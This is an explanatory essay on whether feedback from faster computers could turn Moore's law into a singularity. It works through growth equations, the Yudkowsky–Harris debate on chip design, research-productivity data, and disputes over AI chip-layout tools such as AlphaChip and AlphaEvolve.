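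He then looked at the powers between 1 and 2. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, reduced the problem to a single quantity x, which starts at 1 and grows according to

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n)

A large n means a power only slightly above 1. To solve the equation, one collects the terms in x and integrates:

x^(−1−1/n) dx = dt

n(1 − x^(−1/n)) = t

x = (n/(n − t))^n

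The singularity occurs at t = n, so it comes later as n grows. It disappears only when the power is exactly 1, where growth is an ordinary exponential.

Nagy and colleagues fitted this same curve to their historical series, with their λ equal to −1/n. They found that λ was below zero in all six series, which implies a power slightly above 1 if all the acceleration came from feedback.

In the exchange, which Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil said he found it hard to justify any power above 1 on theoretical grounds. He proposed a logarithm instead, by analogy with a network. If the internet doubles in size, it serves twice as many people, but its value to each of them rises only slightly, perhaps with the logarithm of the number of users. The total value would then grow as n log n, where n is the number of users. In his appendix he applied this to knowledge:

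dW/dt = W + W ln W

If W starts at 1, the solution is exp(exp(t) − 1), another double exponential without a singularity. (Kurzweil printed exp(exp(t)), which solves the equation without the first W, but the shape is the same.) He also argued that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and that a double exponential matched the trends so far.

The network argument is rather weak support, because it concerns the users of a network, and Kurzweil gave no reason why pieces of knowledge should behave like users. His equation is also very close to ones that produce a singularity. Moravec had considered the same equation, written as x(1 + ln x), and found that raising the logarithmic factor to any power above 1 makes x reach infinity in finite time. With a power of 1.1, this happens at t = 10.

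The philosopher Toby Ord gives a general test for a singularity in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). If a quantity A grows at the rate f(A), then 1/f(A) is the time it takes to gain one more unit at that level. Integrating 1/f(A) from the starting value to infinity adds up these times and gives the total time A needs to become infinite. If the total is finite, there is a singularity. The total is finite when f(A) is A^1.1 and infinite when f(A) is A or A log A. The test depends on how f behaves at levels nobody has reached, so measurements of past growth cannot determine the result.

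### Researchers who run on their own chips

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) arrived at Moravec's second equation by a different route. He imagined chip researchers who are software running on the chips they design. He first wrote Moore's law as s = exp(t), where s is computer speed and t is calendar time. But chips improve because people work on them, so he made speed depend instead on y, the total time researchers have experienced. For human researchers, whose brains run at a constant speed, y and t are the same, so past data fit both versions equally well.

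For researchers who run on the chips, experienced time passes faster as the chips improve:

dy/dt = s = exp(y)

exp(−y) dy = dt

y = −ln(C − t)

The constant C sets the date of the singularity. If the researchers start at normal human speed, C is 1 and s = 1/(1 − t). With a human-only doubling time of 18 months, speed becomes infinite after 26 months. The first doubling takes only 13 months because the researchers speed up while they work on it. If they moved to faster chips only after each complete doubling, the doublings would take 18, 9, 4.5 months and so on, for a total of 36 months.

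In this scenario, even a long technical obstacle causes only a short delay. If researchers running at 64 times human speed need ten years of their own time to get chips improving again, the delay lasts about eight weeks on the calendar.

Yudkowsky used the scenario to show how much stronger the feedback would be than in a company whose engineers merely have computers on their desks. He guessed that faster machines would make little difference in such a company. He did not consider the scenario realistic, because factories, robotic hands, sensors and the customers who pay for the chips would all have to speed up along with the researchers.

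### Hanson's objection

In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that growth factors can form a loop, each encouraging the next, without making growth accelerate, and that Yudkowsky's model left out the usual parts of even the simplest standard growth models. Yudkowsky replied that by recursion he meant only replacing a known curve y = F(t) with dy/dt = F(y), and he agreed that this need not produce an explosion.

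A small example bears Hanson out. Let p be the quality of chips and q the quality of design tools. Both start at 1, and each improves at a rate equal to the square root of the other:

dp/dt = √q

dq/dt = √p

Since the two start equal, they stay equal, so dp/dt = √p and p = (1 + t/2)². In this model, better chips always lead to better tools, which lead to better chips. By t = 10, however, chips have improved only 36-fold, compared with 22,026-fold under exponential growth, and their growth rate has dropped to a sixth of its initial value. A forecaster who points to such a loop therefore still has to show that it is strong enough to sustain exponential growth.

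### The economists' condition for an explosion

Economists put that strength into an equation that also allows for problems getting harder. Ord takes it from work by Charles Jones in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, which here can stand for computing speed per dollar. L is the amount of research effort and δ the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work, since twice as many researchers working at the same time usually achieve less than twice as much. β is above zero if new ideas become harder to find as technology advances. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

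growth rate = δ L^λ A^(−β)

If the number of researchers is constant, the growth rate falls as technology improves. Research effort has to grow by β/λ percent for every 1 percent rise in A to keep the growth rate steady. Moore's law could therefore hold for decades without any feedback from computers, as long as the industry kept hiring researchers. Economists have measured how much hiring it took.

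Now let computers do all the research. If H is the amount of money spent on hardware to run them, research effort becomes L = HA, because better technology buys more computing for the same money. Substituting this gives

dA/dt = δ H^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With H constant, this is Moravec's power law again. If λ is greater than β, the power is above 1 and growth explodes. This requires each improvement in computers to add more to research than to the difficulty of the next improvement.

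The same condition applies to human engineers who use computers, with feedback strength in place of λ. If designers' computing power affects hardware progress with a strength of 0.1 and problems never get harder (β = 0), the equation is dx/dt = x^1.1, which has a singularity. If problems do get harder, with β = 0.2, the same feedback gives dx/dt = x^0.9, and growth slows.

A singularity doesn't strictly require computers to do everything. Aghion and colleagues analyzed an economy in which machines perform a share a of the tasks in producing goods and a share b of the tasks in research, and machines accumulate as the economy grows. With β as above, their condition for a Type II explosion is

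σb / ((1 − a)β) > 1

where σ is the percentage by which output rises when technology improves by 1 percent. If a, b and β are all one half, any σ above one half is enough. (Jones has since marked a step in the published proof as wrong and pointed to a corrected proof.)

That result assumes that plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of another. If tasks are poor substitutes for one another, the tasks people still do limit overall growth, and growth rates explode only when machines do all of them. Chip-making looks more like this case, since no amount of simulation replaces a trial wafer. The three economists cite Moore's law as a caution. Computers have become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated, perhaps because other essential inputs improved much more slowly.

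More recent models reach different conclusions about how close the threshold is. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a second loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives a reason to distrust such extrapolations from past research. In the past, a shortage of researchers usually limited progress more than the difficulty of dividing work among them. If automation increases research effort very quickly, dividing the work could become the main obstacle, and the λ that economists estimate from history would be too high.

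### The time each round takes

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, so a gain in speed helps the researchers at once. In reality, they must first design, manufacture and install the next chip. Ord calls this delay the generation time and proves that it determines whether a singularity is possible. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so computing power stays finite however large the gains are.

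Ord illustrates the opposite case with a model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, in which AI systems do all the work behind Moore's law. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, with a singularity after four years. But if no doubling can take less than six months, because a factory needs that long to produce working chips, computers would be 16 times as fast after four years and would then keep doubling every six months. That growth would still be extremely fast, but it would be exponential, and it would last only until the technology approached its physical limits.

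### How similar the early curves look

The following table compares four kinds of growth that all start at 1 with the same growth rate. The third has the same feedback as the plain exponential, but spending rises about 10 percent per unit of time, as in Kurzweil's model.

| Time | Slowing growth, x^0.9 | Plain exponential | Exponential with rising spending | Explosive growth, x^1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
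| 1 | 2.59 | 2.72 | 2.86 | 2.87 |
| 2 | 6.19 | 7.39 | 9.15 | 9.31 |
| 5 | 58 | 148 | 657 | 1,024 |
| 8 | 357 | 2,981 | 210,000 | 9.8 million |
| 10 | 1,024 | 22,026 | 29 million | infinite |

If computing power initially doubles every 18 months, the first row of the table corresponds to about two years after the start and the last to nearly 22. At t = 1, explosive growth is 5 percent ahead of the plain exponential. Estimates of a single old machine's performance can differ by a factor of three, and the two curves do not differ by that much until t = 4, when explosive growth has increased computing power 165-fold.

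A forecaster would also choose the exponential that best fits the data, which makes the difference even harder to see. Computing power on the explosive curve grows a thousandfold between t = 0 and t = 5, yet an exponential drawn through those two endpoints stays within a factor of 1.8 of the curve over that interval. Extended to t = 10, the exponential gives a gain of about a million, while the explosive curve becomes infinite.

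Long records can at least rule out strong feedback. In Moravec's equation, the relative growth rate is proportional to x^(1/n). Over a thousandfold rise in computing power, the growth rate should therefore double if the power (1 + 1/n) is 1.1, grow 32-fold if it is 1.5 and grow a thousandfold if it is 2. No historical series of computing power shows an increase close to the last two. Moravec's doubling times for 1900 to 1980 correspond to a power of about 1.07, and Nordhaus's from the 1940s on correspond to about 1.035.

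We can predict little about the future from such small excesses over 1. The first again gives the failed date of 2000, and the second gives about 2038. We also can't identify the cause from them, because in the table rising spending produces nearly the same numbers as explosive feedback until computing power has grown a great deal. To tell the two apart, an assessor needs evidence from outside the growth curve about how much the industry spent and how much faster its engineers work when they get better computers.

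## Testing whether faster computers speed chip design

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky proposed one way to measure the feedback, which is to imagine changing only the computers that chip designers use and ask how the pace of progress would change. Suppose that in 2008 Intel's engineers had to develop the next generation of chips on computers from 1998. Or suppose they received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they could use the speed but not learn how the machines worked. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows about a hundredfold in ten years, so the engineers would have about a hundredth of their usual computing power in the first case and about a hundred times as much in the second.

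Yudkowsky explained the logic using the example of an investor who unexpectedly receives $10,000. The windfall permanently raises his income if he always reinvests half of such money, but makes no lasting difference if he buys one $100 bond a year regardless. Likewise, a windfall of computing power should show whether chip companies use better computers to make faster progress.

### Seventeen months or nineteen

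Yudkowsky guessed that the effect would be small. The doubling time might fall from 18 months to 17 with the newer computers, or rise to 19 with the older ones. He thought neither the speed of a single processor nor the price of computing power limited Intel's engineers, and he suspected the company spent far less on computing clusters than on salaries and factories. But he had never worked there, and invited anyone from Intel to correct him.

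One commenter objected that Intel could not have simulated its latest experimental chips on 1998 hardware, because simulating a chip takes much more computing power than the chip provides. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines and that the bill would still be a small fraction of its income. He acknowledged that simulating the physics of new kinds of transistor might be harder.

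Jed Harris, who had worked at Intel, including two years in its process engineering division, then disagreed with him from experience. He wrote that more computing power did lead to faster progress, and that the relationship was probably close to linear. A chip can run only as fast as its slowest chain of circuits allows, and engineers find these chains by simulating the chip's physics. More accurate simulations let them leave less safety margin. Shrinking an old design does not avoid the problem, because the physics changes with size and different circuits become the slowest.

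Harris also recalled a colleague who wrote software that used an electron microscope to show electric charges moving inside a working chip. The colleague used it to trace serious manufacturing faults that nobody had been able to diagnose. Faster computers help with such work because people can write their programs in languages that run slowly but make the programs easy to change. Harris doubted that a cluster of old machines could make up for slow processors, since few programmers could split a simulation among many machines.

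When Yudkowsky asked for a number, Harris estimated that chip design would speed up almost in proportion to computing power, so computers from ten years ahead would make the design cycle hundreds of times faster. He was much less sure about process development, which involves many physical experiments that faster computers can't speed up, and he cautiously assumed that it would not get any faster.

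That assumption brings him closer to Yudkowsky than it first appears. The manufacturing process limits how many transistors fit on a chip, so Moore's law in its original sense speeds up only if process development does. Intel would also gain little from designing much the same chip hundreds of times. Harris expected its engineers to use the faster simulations to try more radical designs, such as chips without a central clock or chips that use more of their transistors at once (only about a tenth changed state in any clock cycle). Price-performance could then improve faster even if transistor counts did not.

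### Calculating the effect of a bottleneck

The disagreement is easier to judge with a simple formula. Suppose that a generation of chips takes 18 months, and that a share s of this time shrinks in proportion to computer speed while the rest stays the same. If computers become k times as fast, then

months per generation = 18 × (1 − s + s/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program will run if they speed up one part of it.

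| Share of time that depends on computers | 100 times faster | 100 times slower |
|---|---|---|
| 0.056% | 18.0 months | 19 months |
| 5.6% | 17 months | 118 months |
| 10% | 16.2 months | 196 months |
| 50% | 9.1 months | 909 months |

Even if computers account for half of chip design time, making them 100 times faster only cuts the total by about half. Slowing them down has a much larger effect, because the time it adds has no upper limit.

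Yudkowsky's guess of 17 months implies a share of 5.6 percent, while his guess of 19 months implies 0.056 percent, exactly a hundred times smaller. If the share were 5.6 percent, using the old computers would lengthen a generation to almost ten years.

Both guesses can be right only if engineers adapt. To keep the delay to one month at a share of 5.6 percent, they would have to recover all but a factor of two of the lost speed. They could, for example, use ten times as many computers and run a fifth as many simulations. If computers normally took 2 percent of the development budget, the extra machines would raise the budget by 18 percent, which a profitable company could probably afford. But Harris's doubts about clusters apply to the extra machines, and with fewer simulations, engineers would have to leave larger safety margins and accept slower chips.

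Feedback strength accounts for such adaptation. If the strength is a constant f, computers that are k times as fast multiply the pace of progress by k^f. Yudkowsky's 17 months gives f = ln(18/17) / ln 100, or 0.0124, and his 19 months gives 0.0117. The two guesses therefore agree very well if they are read as describing a weak feedback of constant strength. Using a number also avoids Hanson's complaint that Yudkowsky drew no clear line between a "tremendous" influence and a "fractional" one.

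The formula also assumes that the steps follow one another, but companies often develop a process and design the chips for it at the same time. If the process takes 18 months and the design takes 12, faster computers save no time. Slightly slower computers cause no delay either, but computers 100 times slower would make design by far the longest step. Even an accurate estimate of how long engineers wait for simulations may therefore lead someone to misjudge the effect on the next generation.

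### What happened when clock speeds stalled

Clock speeds nearly stopped rising in the mid-2000s, which provides a partial test. Engineers no longer got much faster processors for work that could not be split among processors. If such work had limited the pace of chip design, Moore's law should have slowed sharply soon afterward. A commenter on *Sustained Strong Recursion* added that if simulations could run on many processors at once, Intel should have been able to get ahead of Moore's law by buying more machines. He found it implausible that parallel software had improved at just the rate needed to keep Moore's law steady.

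Harris thought that programmers had learned to use dozens of processors efficiently, and in many cases hundreds, so Intel could probably keep benefiting from better computers for another ten years. He expected difficulty when engineers wanted to simulate chips in an entirely new way, because parallel programs are harder to rewrite. That might slow major changes in design without affecting routine improvements, but he could not predict how much or when.

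Transistor counts kept rising after the speed of single processors stalled, which is good evidence that this speed was not the main bottleneck. The stall is weaker evidence about computing power in general, because that kept getting cheaper.

### Tyler's wider loop

Tim Tyler, whom Yudkowsky had named as a believer in self-reinforcing progress, thought the test was the wrong calculation. He agreed that Intel's chips had only minor direct effects on productivity at Intel, but he said they also help the people who write Intel's design software, the companies that make its other equipment and everyone who puts useful information on the internet. Yudkowsky's test would leave all these people with modern computers, so one would have to replace every computer in the world to capture the effects Tyler had in mind.

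The argument returned after Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, proposed that each side write down the returns it expected from reinvesting in intelligence, so that those expectations could be tested against historical evidence. *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), an unsigned blog post, objected that Yudkowsky treated Moore's law as the work of engineers whose speed never changed. Their genes might have stayed the same, but their education, software and communications had improved. If so, the 18-month doubling time already includes a good deal of help from machines, and nobody knows what engineers would have achieved without it.

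This is a fair criticism of the baseline, but it does not show how strong the wider loop is. Tyler argued that we would not see steady technological progress if civilization were not improving itself. Yet in Moravec's simplest equation, people who add to knowledge at a constant pace produce exponential growth in computer speed without help from computers. Tyler also credited culture and machines with everything that separates skyscrapers from mud huts, most of which has nothing to do with faster chips.

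### What design software replaced

In the 1960s, engineers usually tested a new circuit by building it from separate components on a board and measuring it. Drafters drew the layout by hand at hundreds of times its final size and cut it into red plastic film, which a camera reduced to make the masks. Colleagues checked the drawings by eye.

Programs took over these jobs one at a time. Circuit simulators such as SPICE, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released in the early 1970s, calculate the voltages and currents in a circuit before anyone builds it. They replaced many of the test boards, which had become a poor guide because components on a chip behave differently from separate ones. Other programs checked every width and gap in a layout against the factory's rules. During the 1980s, companies increasingly used software to place the components and route the wires,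 and synthesis programs began to choose the logic gates, which engineers had previously drawn themselves.

According to SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer*, no chip designed after the mid-1980s would exist without electronic design automation (EDA) software. SemiAnalysis' *EDA Market Primer* estimates that placement, routing and checking would take people 10 to 100 times as long without it. That must be far too low for the largest chips, which, according to the same primer, contain at least 50 billion transistors. Someone who placed one transistor per second for 2,000 hours a year would need about 7,000 years to place that many.

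But none of this measures the feedback from faster computers. When software replaces a drafter, the company saves months of work, but only once. If a program can lay out a chip overnight, a computer ten times as fast can save at most a night. Yudkowsky made a similar point about a compiler that optimizes its own code, which becomes faster once but gains nothing more from optimizing itself again.

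Simulation is different, because engineers can always use more of it. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave the example of a circuit with 128 input bits, which has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs. At a billion tests per second, trying them all would take about 10²² years. Computers 100 times as fast would reduce this to about 10²⁰ years. Engineers would catch more faults, but with steadily diminishing returns unless they also found better ways to choose tests.

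### Design costs with and without better software

The best-known estimates of what design software saves come from the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), a joint plan by industry associations in the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. ITRS's *Design* (2001) estimated that a low-power chip for a handheld computer cost about $15 million to design in 2001, and would have cost $342 million if design methods had not improved since 1993.

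Semiconductor Engineering's *Avoiding A $7.7B Chip Design Cost* reports a later version of the estimate, from a 2013 presentation by Andrew Kahng, a chip design researcher at the University of California, San Diego, who had long worked on the roadmap. Kahng estimated that designing a chip for a portable consumer device cost about $40 million in 2011 and would have cost $7.7 billion without the advances in design software from 1993 to 2009.

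| Year of the chip | Estimated design cost | Cost without later advances | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $15 million | $342 million | 23 |
| 2011 | $40 million | $7.7 billion | 193 |

If the two chips are comparable, the cost of doing the work with 1993 methods rose about 22-fold in ten years because chips became more complicated. More productive software cut that cost by a factor of about eight, so the actual cost rose 2.7-fold.

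The evidence behind these large ratios is thin. Design & Reuse's *DAC 2011* (2011) reports that many people at a design automation conference questioned the data in a widely shown ITRS cost chart. Several said the figures came from one company and a single design, although *DAC 2011* considers them accurate. The $7.7 billion design cost without better software is also hypothetical, since companies would have made simpler chips instead of paying that much.

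Computing power also doesn't account for all the savings. Kahng's chart prominently featured the reuse of ready-made circuit blocks, which saves work on a computer of any speed. The estimates compare old and new design methods, so they don't match Yudkowsky's test, which changes the computers but keeps the methods the same. Much of the new software would run too slowly on old machines to be useful, so some of the savings did depend on computing power, but we can't tell what share to attribute to it.

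Despite these gains, ITRS (2003) called the cost of design the greatest threat to continuing the industry's roadmap. Designing a new chip might cost $15 million, while masks and other one-off manufacturing items cost around $1 million. The 2001 edition noted that manufacturing a chip took weeks while designing and checking it took months or years, and that companies had still invested far more in process technology than in design technology. The number of available transistors was growing faster than designers' ability to use them well.

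That contrast supports Harris's view that companies had much to gain from faster design. It does not make design the slowest part of Moore's law, because the weeks spent manufacturing a chip come after years spent developing the manufacturing process. Accounts of how the design cycle changed are less consistent. Harris said that its length had stayed about the same while chips became hundreds of times more complex. Semico Research's *Complex SoC Silicon Software Design Costs Are Skyrocketing* (2011), a press release for a market report, said that cycles were getting longer and that this sometimes kept companies from updating their designs. Neither account suggests that better computers had shortened the cycle.

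### Eighteen times the research effort

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) used the industry's research spending to study the question. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. By this definition, productivity is constant if a constant number of researchers can keep the technology growing at a constant rate.

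To estimate the number of researchers, Bloom and colleagues added up the research and development spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 chip-equipment makers. They used patents to estimate how much of each conglomerate's research concerned semiconductors. They then divided the total by the average income of college-educated men to get the number of skilled people the companies could have hired with that money. For the growth rate, they assumed that transistor counts had doubled every two years since 1971.

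By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8 percent a year, while the growth rate stayed the same. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, halving about every ten years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) kept the 18-fold figure in the version published in the *American Economic Review*.

The result depends on which research one counts. In other versions that cover the whole industry, the fall in productivity ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold. The 8-fold version counts each company's research in proportion to the fraction of its patents that cover semiconductor devices. This leaves out much of the work on processor architecture, so it is closer to a measure of process research. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold fall, mostly because the company was so small in 1971, when it accounted for only 0.4 percent of the industry's estimated research.

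Bloom and colleagues also considered that they might have missed some early research, which would exaggerate the increase in research effort. To reduce this risk, they included companies that have since faded, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. Some research may also have been duplicated, but productivity still falls about fourfold if the growth rate of research effort is halved to allow for this, an adjustment Bloom and colleagues consider extreme.

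Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary, objected to treating exponential growth as the normal result of constant effort. After 25 doublings, a chip is 32 million times as dense as at the start, and the next doubling adds another 32 million times the original density, so it is unsurprising that it takes more researchers than the first did. By the economists' figures, transistor counts grew about 3 million-fold between 1971 and 2014. Productivity, measured as the number of transistors each researcher adds to a chip per year, rose about 165,000-fold.

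Both calculations are correct, and Bloom and colleagues wrote that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title. A forecaster who extends an exponential trend needs to know what it takes to maintain it, so Bloom and colleagues' definition is more useful here. The blog Nintil, in a critical discussion of the paper, describes it as a calculation of what each year's progress requires, which does not show that progress has stagnated.

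The figures also give a value for the difficulty term in the economists' growth equation. Research effort grew 6.8 percent a year while transistor counts grew 35 percent (both are logarithmic rates), so effort had to rise about 0.19 percent for every 1 percent increase in transistors. If research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, the equation implies that transistor counts would have grown only about 1,100-fold by 2014. The gain would have been about 3,200-fold under the 8-fold estimate.

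These numbers already include the help researchers got from better computers. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by dividing spending by wages, with no adjustment for falling computer prices, so a team that spent the same amount on much faster machines counted as the same effort. Any gains from faster machines, better design software or useful information on the internet would have raised measured research productivity, but it still fell. This answers part of Tyler's argument, because progress became harder faster than researchers became more capable, even with all the indirect help he described.

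But Tyler's loop could also work through the market. Cheaper computing attracts more customers, whose money pays for more research. This would appear in the data as an increase in effort, and may explain much of the 18-fold rise. Moore's law would then be self-reinforcing in a sense, but the feedback would weaken if customers stopped spending more on chips.

### Did companies simply work to a schedule?

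Bloom and colleagues noted that companies often treat a doubling of transistor density as a target for their research. If they spend whatever it takes to meet that target, Moore's law is partly a self-fulfilling prophecy. Yudkowsky suggested a similar explanation that doesn't require companies to agree on a target. If customers value each doubling of computing power about equally, Intel will spend enough to achieve the next one and no more.

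In either version, better computers would save the companies money without speeding up progress. Yudkowsky's test would then give 18 months in both cases, even if computers were extremely useful. Someone who looked only at the doubling time would wrongly conclude that there was no feedback, when the feedback would have changed the size of the research budget. The roadmap makes this more plausible, because equipment makers, software companies and chip designers could all plan for the same date. A design team that finished a year early might have had no factory ready to make its chip.

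A schedule explains the steadiness of Moore's law better than feedback does. One would expect companies working toward a target to increase research effort by just enough to keep the growth rate constant, but there is no obvious reason for this to happen if computers drove most of the progress. Still, the evidence is weaker than it looks, because Bloom and colleagues assumed a constant growth rate instead of measuring it year by year. Tuomi's figures for Intel's processors show much more variation.

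Competition also gives companies a reason to finish chips ahead of schedule. SemiAnalysis estimates that finishing a chip in 18 months instead of 24 could be worth more than $100 million for a product with sales of $200 million. That estimate seems high, but even a much smaller gain would justify buying more computers if computing power were the only thing holding a team back.

A target also doesn't guarantee success. The same roadmap included models of future clock frequency, but clock speeds still stalled. Companies set their own budgets but can't choose how much progress the money will buy. A schedule can keep growth steady only while the next step is physically possible and customers will pay for it.

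### Speeding up or keeping up

Faster computers can be necessary to keep chip development from slowing down without making it speed up. Suppose that each generation of chips needs 17 months of human, laboratory and factory work and one month of computing, and that the amount of computing doubles with each generation because chips become more complex. If the engineers' computers also double in speed each generation, the computing always takes one month and every generation takes 18 months. If their computers stop improving, successive generations take 18, 19, 21, 25, 33 and 49 months.

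For growth to accelerate, computers would have to reduce the total work faster than complexity adds to it. Bloom and colleagues' data suggest that complexity added work faster, since the industry needed more and more researchers even as its computers improved. The feedback from computers would have had to be about 0.19 stronger even to sustain the historical growth rate with a constant research effort. If Yudkowsky's estimate of 0.012 for the actual feedback strength is right, computers offset only about 6 percent of the growing difficulty. The feedback could have been stronger and still fit the same data, but only if the underlying difficulty also grew faster.

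*Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* quotes Yudkowsky's account of his first meeting with Kurzweil. Yudkowsky asked why Kurzweil's chart continued along the same curve even after a $1,000 computer had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil answered that Moore's law would continue because of machine superintelligence. Yudkowsky thought that much faster engineers should push progress above the old curve. Kurzweil's answer requires the remaining problems to become harder at about the same rate as the engineers improve, which would be quite a coincidence over such a huge range.

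The example of 17 months of other work and one month of computing also qualifies Yudkowsky's scenario of researchers who run on their own chips. If all the other work sped up along with the researchers, it would take 17 months in the first generation, 8.5 in the second and 4.25 in the third. But the computing would still take a month each time, because the faster chips would have more complex successors to simulate. The generations would therefore last 18, 9.5 and 5.25 months, and later ones would approach one month but never fall below it. This rules out a singularity by Ord's argument about generation times. In today's industry, by contrast, the other work would still take most of the time, and machine-learning design tools could shorten only the part that engineers spend on design.

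## AI systems that design chips

With conventional design software, people still decide what to build, judge the results and fix whatever fails, so a faster computer mostly shortens the wait between their decisions. AI systems that make some of these decisions could strengthen the feedback considerably. Suppose a generation of chips takes 18 months to develop: one month of computing, eight months of design work by engineers, and nine months in the laboratory and factory. Making the computing instantaneous would save one month. If AI systems also took over the engineers' work and did it ten times as fast, a generation would take just under ten months.

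Cheaper computing would also let a company run more copies of its AI chip designers for the same money, as in the economists' model in which computers do all the research. All of this assumes that AI systems design chips as well as engineers do, and the best-known attempt led to a long dispute about whether they do.

### Google's layout program

In June 2021, a Google team published a paper in *Nature* on a program that arranges the large blocks of a chip, such as its memory arrays. They claimed that the program took under six hours to produce layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". Google later named the program AlphaChip.

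The program divides the chip's surface into a grid and places the blocks one at a time. A conventional algorithm then arranges the small logic cells around them in clusters. The finished layout gets a score based on estimated wire length and on how crowded the components and wires are. The program learns to make higher-scoring placements through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. It can also train on older chips first, which is called pre-training. The team compared its layouts with those of Google's engineers, an academic program called RePlAce, and simulated annealing, an older method that makes random changes and becomes less likely to accept bad ones as it runs.

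A second group at Google concluded in 2022 that well-tuned simulated annealing did better than the original team's method. Andrew Kahng and his colleagues published a critical re-test in 2023. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied for the original team in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), objecting that Kahng's group had skipped pre-training, stopped training too early and used only 26 parallel processes to generate practice layouts, compared with 512 in the *Nature* paper. The test chips also used older technology than Google's. According to the reply, a Google committee had found that the second group's experiments did not support its conclusions, and *Nature* reviewed the original paper again and upheld it in 2024.

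Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tried to meet these objections in a later revision of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). They started from the pre-trained model that Google released in August 2024, used 256 parallel processes, doubled the recommended length of training and added test chips in 7-nanometer technology. They then completed each layout with commercial software and measured the result. The table below shows their figures for one of the larger 7-nanometer designs, a four-core processor with 220 large blocks.

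| Method | Total wire length | Total timing shortfall | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's program, pre-trained | 8.9 m | 1,449 ns | 58 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 7.3 m | 425 ns | 10 hours |
| Commercial software | 6.1 m | 240 ns | 39 minutes |
| Human experts | 6.5 m | 357 ns | under 12 hours |

Google's program did relatively badly on this design. Across nine test cases, its layouts had a smaller timing shortfall than those from simulated annealing in six but longer wires in seven. Human experts did better overall in five of the six cases with large designs. Cheng and colleagues also found that the score the program learns to improve was a poor guide to the finished chip's timing. Goldie and colleagues had answered an earlier version of that criticism by pointing out that machine learning often succeeds with imperfect targets.

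They had also called it unfair to compare their method with commercial software released years later. But when Kahng's group ran the 2019 version of that software on a smaller 7-nanometer design, it produced a layout with wires still 13 percent shorter than in the one from Google's program, although the timing was slightly worse.

The re-test addresses most of the technical objections and makes the broad claim of 2021 hard to accept for these public designs. The group left out a newer option that combines the program with another placement method, because they wanted to test the original claim. The re-test is weaker evidence about Google's own chips, whose designs are secret. In a blind internal comparison in 2020, Google's engineers ranked layouts for 20 blocks of the company's AI chips, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). According to Goldie and colleagues, their program beat one commercial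 product 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with the rest tied, but license terms prevent Google from publishing the details.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Kahng helped write RePlAce, and Igor Markov, another leading critic, co-wrote the second Google group's study and later worked for a company that sells competing software.

Google has used the program in real chips. Goldie and colleagues list 10 of its layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, the next generation. Google runs these chips in its data centers, so the layouts are good enough for an expensive commercial product. But we can't tell from this how much worse the chips would have been with other layouts, or whether they would have been finished later.

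### Circuits written by language models

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to propose changes to a program and automatic tests to decide which ones to keep and build on. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve had removed unnecessary bits from a heavily optimized circuit for matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks. The new version had to pass checks that it still worked correctly, and Google added it to the design of an upcoming TPU. Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* attributed the claim of an improvement to DeepMind and noted that researchers outside the company could not yet use the system.

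A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the silicon of the next-generation TPU included a circuit proposed by the system, and that engineers now used AlphaEvolve regularly in TPU design. The checks establish that the circuit produces the right answers, but neither announcement gives the savings in area, power or time, so outsiders can't tell whether they were large or negligible.

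One of AlphaEvolve's software improvements was a rule for scheduling work in Google's data centers. Google DeepMind put the gain at 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing resources. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, ordinary hardware progress delivers the same gain in about a week.

AlphaEvolve has also sped up computational lithography, the calculations that distort mask patterns so that they print correctly. Google DeepMind reported a "multi-fold" speed-up at Substrate, a chip-manufacturing company, which could then run much larger simulations. Google DeepMind did not give an exact factor or claim that any chip was finished sooner. If these calculations took two weeks of an 18-month chip generation, eliminating them would shorten the generation by less than 3 percent. Larger simulations could matter more if they replaced some of the trial wafers needed to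 develop a new process.

Other language-model systems target different stages of design. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey of autonomous chip design, lists several, including VerilogCoder, which writes circuit code and traces errors through simulated signals, and Saarthi, which tries to prove mathematically that a circuit meets its specification. Researchers usually test such systems on sets of design exercises. A good score shows that a system can write circuits that pass a simulation, but a working chip also has to meet its timing and power targets after layout and be manufactured without serious faults. Measuring whether a system saves time would require comparing a team that uses it with a similar team that works without it.

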